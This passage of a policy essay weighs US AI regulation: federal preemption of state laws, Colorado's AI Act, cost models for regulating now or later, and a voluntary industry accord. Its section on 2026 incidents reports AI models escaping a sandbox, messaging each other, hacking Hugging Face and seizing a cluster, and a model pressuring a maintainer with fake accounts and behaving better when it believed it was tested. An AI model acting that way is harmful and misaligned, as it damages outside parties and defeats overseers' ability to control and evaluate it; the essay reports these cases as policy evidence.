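The first big attempt at preemption came in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the budget bill, without any federal standard to replace them. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version, but Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. Republican leaders then considered adding preemption to the yearly defence bill, but that effort also failed. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the idea a "subsidy to Big Tech".

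A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so Trump's order works indirectly. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides state ones, but its deadline doesn't start running until the list is published.

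The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline and still had not published the list in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. Without the list, the broadband penalty had no targets.

In court, the administration has mostly joined cases that Elon Musk's company xAI had already started. In April the Justice Department intervened in xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act, a law on discrimination. In August it filed a statement supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. Neither law is an AI safety rule. *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* (Gil, 2026) reports that the department warned of a patchwork but did not explicitly ask the judge to block the Minnesota law. According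 to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge declined to block it on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and xAI appealed.

### How many state laws there are

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Companies may need to track all of the bills, but only the enacted laws create duties, and those average fewer than three per state.

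Very few of these laws concern severe harm from frontier models. When CCIA published its count in November 2025, California's SB 53 was the only one. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. The rest cover a wide range of subjects. For example, Utah requires some businesses to tell customers when they are talking to an AI, and Colorado bans algorithms that landlords use to set rents.

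None of the three frontier laws requires a company to get a state's approval before releasing a model, so a developer currently needs no state approvals, rather than 50. The objection about start-ups is also weak against these laws, because the full duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue. It is stronger against the state laws on hiring software or chatbots, which apply to many small companies.

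CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association's economist assumes preemption would cause. The estimate therefore provides little evidence about the cost of complying with differing laws, and almost none about the three laws on frontier models.

### Conflict and overlap

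Two laws conflict if obeying one means breaking the other. They overlap if a company can satisfy both by meeting the stricter requirement on each point. Conflicting laws might force a company to leave a state or build a separate product for it, whereas overlapping laws mostly add paperwork.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act overlap enough that a developer can write one safety framework for both states and publish one transparency report per model. Their deadlines for incident reports differ, but a company that meets the shorter one in each case complies with both. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with the Illinois bill and finds the same basic structure in all three, with a few differences that a large company could accommodate.

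| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | What satisfies all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| File ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes | Two filings |
| Pay for an outside audit | No | No | Yes | One audit |
| Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | Yes | No | Yes | One channel |

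How much a patchwork costs depends on how much of the work a company can reuse. If the first state's law costs *C* a year and each further state adds a fraction *f* of that, then *n* states cost

*C* × (1 + *f* × (*n* − 1))

If *C* is $1 million a year, the round figure used earlier, and each additional state adds 10% of that, compliance costs $1.2 million a year in three states and $5.9 million in fifty. If none of the work for one state can be reused in another, compliance in all fifty costs $50 million, a tenth of the revenue of a company at California's threshold. The overlap between SB 53 and the RAISE Act suggests that *f* is low now, though nobody has measured it.

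The burden of complying with both New York's and California's laws might not stay low. New York's new AI office can write further rules, and California is due to review its definitions by January 2027, so the two laws could become less alike. Even if every state passed the same law, fifty attorneys general could interpret it differently. Companies also have to track every bill that might pass, which takes more work as more legislatures consider bills, even if few become law.

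Critics also object that if companies everywhere follow the strictest state's law, that state makes national policy. About eight in nine Americans live outside California, for example, and have no vote there. Overlap between state laws does not answer this objection.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law is much better evidence for the critics. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the AI Act in May 2024 despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers of these systems and businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

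That duty differs from publishing a safety framework because it concerns what a system produces, and states disagree about what counts as fair. Suppose one state required hiring software to pass similar shares of men and women, and another forbade any adjustment by sex. No single version could obey both laws. The act also applied to ordinary employers, and KUNC (2026) reported that the Justice Department told the court the act's paperwork would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups".

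Colorado's act never took effect. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in the 2025 session and postponed the start from February to June 2026. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and covers only automated technology used to make consequential decisions. Morrison Foerster (2026) points out that it still applies to many businesses.

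Both sides can use this history. Colorado passed a law that its own governor doubted, and companies spent two years preparing for duties that then disappeared. That burden was real, though a count of laws in force would miss it. On the other hand, the state corrected the law before anyone had to obey it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* records the industry's fear that technology companies would avoid doing business in Colorado, but that fear was never tested. It is hard to say how much of the retreat was due to the lawsuit and how much to two years of lobbying by local businesses.

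Opponents of state laws often use Colorado's act to argue against all of them. It was the only state law Trump's order named. The White House also defended its March framework by pointing to "woke" state laws, and Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, a report for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, gives New York's RAISE Act as one of its examples. But the RAISE Act covers catastrophic risk and has no rules on discrimination, so any flaws in Colorado's law are no reason to preempt it.

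### Earlier patchworks

The US has had differing state laws on data breaches for over twenty years. In July 2003, California became the first state to make companies tell people when someone had stolen their data. By 2018 every state had such a law, each with its own deadlines and definitions, and Congress had never passed a national one.

Some state breach-notification laws conflict. California requires a company's letter to describe what happened, while Massachusetts forbids the letter to its residents from describing the nature of the breach. Companies cope by sending different letters to different states. This is a nuisance and adds legal work, but it hasn't stopped companies from doing business nationally.

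The laws also reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6.1%, according to *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). The study compared changes in reported identity theft from 2002 to 2009 in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that hadn't yet. A single national law would have made this comparison impossible, because there would have been no states without one. The true effect may be larger, because companies sometimes notified people in states without a law. In 2005, for example, the data broker ChoicePoint first wrote only to about 35,000 Californians, then to some 110,000 people elsewhere after other states complained. The study did not measure what the differences between the laws cost companies.

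Critics of patchworks usually cite a 2022 report on privacy laws by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank behind the disputed €31 billion estimate for the EU's AI Act. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* estimated that fifty state laws would cost companies outside each state between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years.

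The trillion-dollar estimate depends on every state passing a privacy law and on companies paying a good deal again to comply with each one. By the end of 2025, only about 20 states had a comprehensive privacy law, and most had borrowed heavily from Virginia's, which makes it easier for companies to reuse their compliance work. Privacy laws also cover a vast number of ordinary businesses. The estimate may be a fair warning about fifty versions of Colorado's act, but it doesn't apply to laws that bind a handful of AI developers.

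Europe is better evidence for the critics. Bradford and Draghi disagree about how much regulation held Europe back, but both also blame its separate national markets. If they are right, fragmentation can hold an industry back even where each country's rules are bearable. But besides differing technology laws, European companies face different languages, tax systems and bankruptcy courts, which American companies mostly don't.

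Congress compromised on car emissions. In 1967 it barred states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California, which already had standards, apply for waivers. Ten years later it allowed other states to copy California's standards exactly. Carmakers therefore faced at most two sets of rules, and more than a dozen states chose the stricter one. National standards often followed California's. For example, the greenhouse gas limits that the Obama administration adopted in 2010 largely matched the state's.

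This arrangement limited the number of rules while still allowing experiments, but it didn't settle who should decide. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions revoking the waivers for California's newest standards, including its plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. AI developers have even more reason than carmakers to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, because they train a frontier model once for all their customers, while carmakers can fit different exhaust systems to different cars.

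### The constitutional argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have long inferred that states may not unduly burden that trade even when Congress has not legislated, a principle called the dormant Commerce Clause. Trump's order relies on this principle when it directs the task force to challenge laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce". If courts accepted the argument against SB 53, companies would not need Congress to preempt the law.

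The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to sustain in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa and North Carolina had to rebuild their barns or lose the California market. The producers argued that a state may not in effect control business practices elsewhere, but all nine justices rejected that as a general rule.

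The producers also relied on an older test, under which a court can strike down a law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. They lost on that too, but only by 5 to 4, and most of the justices wanted to keep the test. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, concedes that the ruling narrowed the doctrine but considers it "far from dormant".

SB 53 looks fairly safe under this ruling because it treats Californian and outside companies alike, and the developers it mainly affects are based in California. Its burden is also small compared with rebuilding a barn. A company with no staff or customers in California would have a stronger case against the law, since the Court did not clearly approve of laws that directly regulate people with no connection to the state.

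The administration has made little use of the argument so far. Its complaint against Colorado claimed that the state's law violated the right to equal protection and did not mention effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, has instead proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules against deception. The FTC's theory is that a state can't force a model to give false answers when federal law forbids deceiving customers. That theory doesn't apply to a law that requires companies to publish a safety framework.

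### Full preemption or a federal floor

Congress can end the patchwork of state laws, which the courts probably won't do. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Supporters and opponents of state laws can therefore both want a federal rule but disagree about what should happen to the state laws.

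Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have now tried three approaches to preempting state AI laws. The three-year preemption in their June draft covered laws on the development of AI models but not laws on how companies offer and use them. Future of Privacy Forum warned that the two are hard to separate, since a law on chatbots might require a developer to change how it trains the model. The narrower July version, the FRONTIER Act, barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Capitol Releases reports that this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft.

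On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a summary that replaced this clause with "floor preemption", which sets a national minimum but leaves stricter state laws in force.

Full preemption gives companies the single set of duties they ask for, but it makes any mistake in the federal law hard to fix. For example, the Commerce Department could raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that. If a model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, California could lower its own threshold, whereas under the July version the state might have had to wait for Congress to act.

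A federal floor avoids this problem but does little about the patchwork. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audits could all remain in force wherever they are stricter than the federal law, and other states could add to them. A company that already obeys all three might even have to prepare a fourth set of filings. Opponents who want one national rule therefore have a reasonable objection to the November version's preemption clause, though this objection does not apply to the audits.

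Congress could remove much of the duplication without full preemption by making states accept a federal report or audit wherever it covers what their own laws require. SB 53 already lets California do this for incident reports if the federal requirement is strict enough. Congress could also copy the law on car emissions and allow one alternative standard that other states may adopt only word for word. Or it could preempt state laws for a few years at a time, as the June draft did, so that a weak federal law would not last by default. Trahan has not released the full text of the new version, so companies can't tell whether California or New York would accept a federal filing.

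## Whether it is too early to regulate

Politicians who call AI safety rules premature can mean different things. Some think the harms will never happen. Others think the harms might happen, but that nobody understands them well enough yet to legislate. Still others worry that AI changes so fast that any rule written today will soon be out of date. Even someone who is very afraid of AI can hold that last view.

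President Trump has come closest to denying the harms. In September 2026 he called the warnings a hoax, and *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. He had sounded less sure in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. According to Mitchell, he told reporters, "We're looking at controls," and added that "we have to be careful in both ways".

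Senator Ted Cruz's warning against legislating "hastily" is mostly about whether AI is understood well enough to regulate. California Governor Gavin Newsom demanded more evidence and also worried that rules would not fit a changing technology. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his description of AI as "fast-moving".

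The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change its course but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so many companies and customers depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma gives no general reason to wait, because acting late is also difficult. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, argues that the dilemma is worse for AI because its abilities advance within months, whereas earlier technologies took decades to spread.

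### What waiting is worth

A simple test for a rule is whether

*p* × *a* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the yearly probability of the harm, *a* is the share of it that the rule would prevent, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the rule's yearly cost. Suppose that a $100 billion disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and that an audit rule would prevent one such disaster in ten. The rule saves 0.02 × 0.1 × $100 billion, or $200 million a year on average. It is worth having if it costs $150 million a year but not if it costs $250 million.

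Waiting can still be better than adopting a rule that passes this test. Suppose the 2% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, a yearly risk of 4% and a yearly risk of zero, and a year of research will reveal which is true. If Congress adopts the $150 million rule now and can never repeal it, the expected gain is $50 million a year, or $500 million over ten years. If Congress waits, it gains nothing in the first year, then adopts the rule only if the risk is 4%. The gain would then be $250 million a year for nine years, or $2,250 million. Because there is a 50% chance of this, the expected gain from waiting is $1,125 million, more than twice the expected gain from adopting the rule now.

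Acting now is better if Congress can repeal the rule, because it can gain $50 million in the first year and drop the rule if the danger turns out to be zero. Acting now can also be better if nobody can undo the harm. For example, if the disaster does $100 billion of damage every year for 20 years, *H* is $2 trillion, and a year without protection costs so much that even a permanent rule is better than waiting.

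| Case | Expected gain from acting now | Expected gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule, $100 billion harm | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Repealable rule, $100 billion harm | $1.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Permanent rule, $2 trillion harm | $38.5 billion | $35.3 billion |

These sums ignore interest and assume that a year is enough to settle the matter, which favors waiting. If the research settles nothing, the public goes a year without protection and gains nothing. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a rule would be hard to repeal, society could recover from the harm, and research is likely to give an answer soon. Critics are often right that a rule would be hard to repeal, since legislatures rarely repeal a law that is merely useless.

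### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI while it is still learning about the dangers. In their model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, an industry that has switched suffers damage greater than the technology's benefits, and may be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. An industry should switch once

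yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

where *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive, *η* is the probability of being unable to switch back, and *L* is the total future loss from being stuck.

In the paper's example, *μ* starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear (*λ* = 0.05), and half of the industries can't switch back (*η* = 0.5). The gain must then exceed 0.5% of *L*. Even for the safest industry, *L* is about 50 times its yearly output, so the new technology would have to raise output by 25% immediately. Twenty years without a disaster would lower *μ* to about 8% and the required gain in output to about 10%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

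Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a more powerful technology should spread more slowly. The potential damage grows with the technology's abilities, and when the benefits will keep growing for a very long time, a short delay sacrifices only a small part of them. This result holds only if the damage is larger than the benefits. For industries where the damage is smaller, they found that faster improvement should mean faster adoption, though still gradual.

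They also found that unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reached a similar conclusion about unregulated markets using a different model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

The main objection is that people may have to use AI to find out what is wrong with it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harms as time passes, however few industries have adopted AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harms come to light only through use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. The expected result of using it in the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, but using it reveals whether it is harmful.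 If society can then stop, it continues only in the 70% of cases where AI is harmless, which adds 0.7 and brings the expected total to 0.5. If society can't stop, the 30% of cases where AI is harmful subtract a further 0.9, and the expected total is −0.4.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raised the same point about early use. It also objected that a rival country with worse safety procedures might get ahead, and that a regulator might make AI more dangerous, for example by pushing development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might help people learn, and call their paper a first attempt.

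In practice, people learn about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns in both ways and cares less than society does about the harms. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how fast the technology can expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The cap does no damage when a company has private reasons to go slower, because in the model those reasons are good for everyone else too. But the regulator has to be able to measure the expansion, which is much harder in reality than in a model.

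Delay may also give safety researchers time to reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a developer that does only safety research for a while and then resumes development, reaching each milestone at most a year late. In one scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The result depends on how quickly safety research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can stay within both the limit on risk and the one-year limit on delay.

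These models show a problem with the claim that AI's risks are too poorly understood to regulate. Politicians cite that uncertainty as a reason to delay legislation, but in Acemoglu and Lensman's model it is a reason to delay the technology. Whether to delay the legislation or the technology depends largely on which would be harder to reverse. The models do not cover audits or safety frameworks, which don't limit how fast companies can expand.

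### How much risk growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. People should keep using it as long as

*v* < *g* / *δ*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans today, since economists value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and people consume about $40,000. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them.

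With a 1% yearly risk, *g* / *δ* is 10, so people should continue until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility), consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster (a curvature parameter *γ* of 2 instead of 1), people should stop after four and a half years, at a cumulative extinction risk of 4%. With a 2% yearly risk, *g* / *δ* is 5, which is below the starting *v* of 6, so they should never start.

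Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting for each benefit.

| Value of extra consumption | 10% yearly growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Falls faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
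| Falls fastest (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth isn't worth a large risk to human life, unless the value of extra consumption falls unusually slowly as people get richer. Longer lives are worth such a risk, because both the gain and the possible loss are years of life. Anyone who expects AI to cure most diseases therefore has a much better argument for developing it quickly than someone who expects it to raise GDP.

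Jones uses yearly risks of 1% and 2% as illustrations and calls them "completely made up". He notes that the model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would dispute. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds a pause to the model. After he corrected an error in the code in August 2025, some cases favoured pausing.

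Jones's follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk was justified in most of the scenarios considered, even with no weight on future generations. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* points to huge uncertainty about the inputs but says that economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data.

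### The incidents of 2026

The claim that the harms will not happen became harder to defend in July 2026. In May and June, OpenAI was training a research model that it never meant to release. Copies of the model found ways to reach the internet from a closed environment and to leave each other messages, though OpenAI had allowed neither. In July, the company tested the hacking abilities of this model and several others. The models got stuck on problems that may have had no solution, and searched other companies' computers for the answers. They broke into Hugging Face, which they had identified as a possible source. Mitchell reported that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days.

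According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An update to OpenAI's first disclosure (2026) adds that the models got into four accounts on four other services. But OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, and no other break-in of similar severity. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case, disclosed the day before, in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

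The other incident took place in July, during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack if told that the target was a real and unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often stated that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

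These incidents disprove the claim that AI models won't attack anyone unless a person tells them to. They also show that a leading developer can miss the signs. A team at OpenAI saw some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

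The two incidents provide much less evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Neither seems to have come close to the 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage that the FRONTIER Act counts as severe. OpenAI's models were trying to get test answers, and nothing in the company's account suggests that they were seeking lasting power. Both tests ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make such break-ins over 100 times rarer. It also found that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. Some of the models also refused to take part.

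A sceptic could fairly say that a model built to hack, with its safeguards off, was likely to hack something. How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on how likely they would be if AI posed no catastrophic danger. Suppose a person thought there was a 10% chance of such a danger, and that incidents like these were 90% likely if it existed and 50% likely if it didn't. The incidents should raise that person's estimate of the danger to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 17%, which is a real increase but far from proof.

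### What experts disagree about

AI experts and forecasters disagreed widely about the risk before these incidents. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term predictions, gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and hardly changed their estimates, which suggests that a bit more discussion is unlikely to settle the matter.

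But this disagreement matters less for policy than it seems to. If we take the lower figure, count only the roughly 340 million people in the United States, and value each life at Jones's $10 million, a rule that removed a thousandth of the risk would be worth about $13 billion, or around $170 million a year until 2100. That is far more than the estimated cost of publishing safety frameworks. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that a society might sensibly give up a substantial share of its consumption to avoid a tiny risk of extinction.

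The weak point in this calculation is *a*, the share of the risk that a rule removes. Nobody has measured it for any AI rule, and it could be zero or negative for a badly designed one. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate can still reasonably oppose a rule on the grounds that it won't work, an argument that isn't needed by someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion.

Evidence on particular dangers sometimes favours the sceptics. AI models beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge, raising fears that they could help amateurs make weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory, some of whom could use AI models. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. Written tests don't measure manual skill or whether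 a beginner knows what to ask.

The trial is much better evidence than a benchmark score, but it goes out of date quickly. The models in it date from mid-2025, and developers have released several stronger generations since. A non-significant result also can't rule out a modest effect, and because the participants were novices, the trial provides little evidence about how much AI helps a trained biologist.

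### How much evidence a rule needs

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy are themselves disputed. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued that scientific understanding should guide policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. The co-authors included Fei-Fei Li, who opposed SB 1047.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Evidence is easiest to gather for harms that are frequent and already happening, and a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no data. They also note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a reason to check who is asking for evidence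 and why, but not every such request is a delaying tactic.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want the first rules to help governments find and study the risks. They list 15 ways to do this and say that the United States and six other jurisdictions have substantial room to adopt more of them. Bommasani and colleagues also want policy to generate evidence. The remaining dispute is over what to do about a risk that might be catastrophic while the evidence is still coming in. More data won't settle that, because the answer depends on how one weighs the harm of regulating too early against the harm of regulating too late.

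Refusing even to collect evidence is the hardest position to defend. A politician who opposes rules because nobody understands the risks should support mandatory incident reporting, unless it costs more than the information is worth.

### Rules that can change

Reporting duties can be valuable even when they prevent no harm directly. In the earlier example with the permanent rule, acting at once was worth $500 million. Suppose Congress instead required a year of reports that had a one-in-five chance of revealing whether the danger was real. If they did, the expected gain would be $1,125 million, as in the earlier case. If they did not, Congress would adopt the rule a year late and gain $450 million. The average is $585 million, which is $85 million more than acting at once. If ten companies each spent $1 million on reports, the total cost would be $10 million, well below the $85 million gain.

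Some evidence already supports the worry that rules written now will fit badly. Within about a year, the 10²⁶ threshold had apparently failed to cover the Hugging Face incident. This is a good argument against fixing such numbers in a law that is hard to amend, but a weaker one against having the law, since a reporting duty with a better threshold would have covered the incident.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, makes a mistaken rule easier to get rid of, which removes much of the advantage of waiting to regulate. But legislators often renew laws without much thought. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A divided Congress could also fail to renew a useful safety rule, and companies might put off investing in compliance if they expected the rule to expire.

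Regular review avoids a sudden lapse by letting an agency adjust the details while the law stays in force. Gans also wants rules that respond to new information, and finds in another paper that liability after the fact often works better than restrictions in advance. The adjustable speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model depends on the regulator being able to change the rules as it learns more. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

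Reviewing rules also requires officials who can tell when a rule has stopped working, and governments can't hire and train them quickly. *Radical Optionality* argues for building that capacity now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI. A government that waits for better evidence will also need these officials to interpret it.

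## Whether existing law and voluntary commitments are enough

A safety law is only worth having if companies would behave worse without it, and President Trump thinks they wouldn't. After lunch with the heads of the AI companies on 29 September 2026, he told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". He added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. When someone asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he said it was "because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call.

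A better argument against new regulation depends on companies' own interests preventing most of the harm and existing law dealing with most of the rest. A developer knows its models far better than any official does and can change a test in an afternoon. It would also lose customers, staff and investors after a disaster. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and no law required it to ask anyone's permission. If a company is careless anyway, its victims can sue, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate, and prosecutors can bring charges.

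### The White House accord

Trump signed the accord that afternoon with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the lunch, but neither company signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates for these checks that the companies agreed to on 3 December.

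| What the accord calls for | What the companies agreed to in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking other systems | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December, with no date for finishing the audit |
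| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January |

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The accord's text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

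The White House task force on AI now oversees the accord. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). In mid-October the task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord's first deadline is at the end of December, so it is too early to judge the accord by its results.

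On paper, the accord goes further than California's SB 53 in one respect, because it includes outside audits, which legislators removed from that law. But the auditors report to the company's board, so the public may never learn of a bad result. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) also pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what the accord covers.

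That overlap makes it harder to argue that audits would slow the industry down. If six companies will voluntarily pay for an outside auditor, a law requiring one adds little to their costs. The law would mainly bind companies that did not sign and stop the signatories from quitting. A critic can fairly reply that companies can drop a useless audit more easily than Congress can repeal a law requiring it.

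### What became of earlier promises

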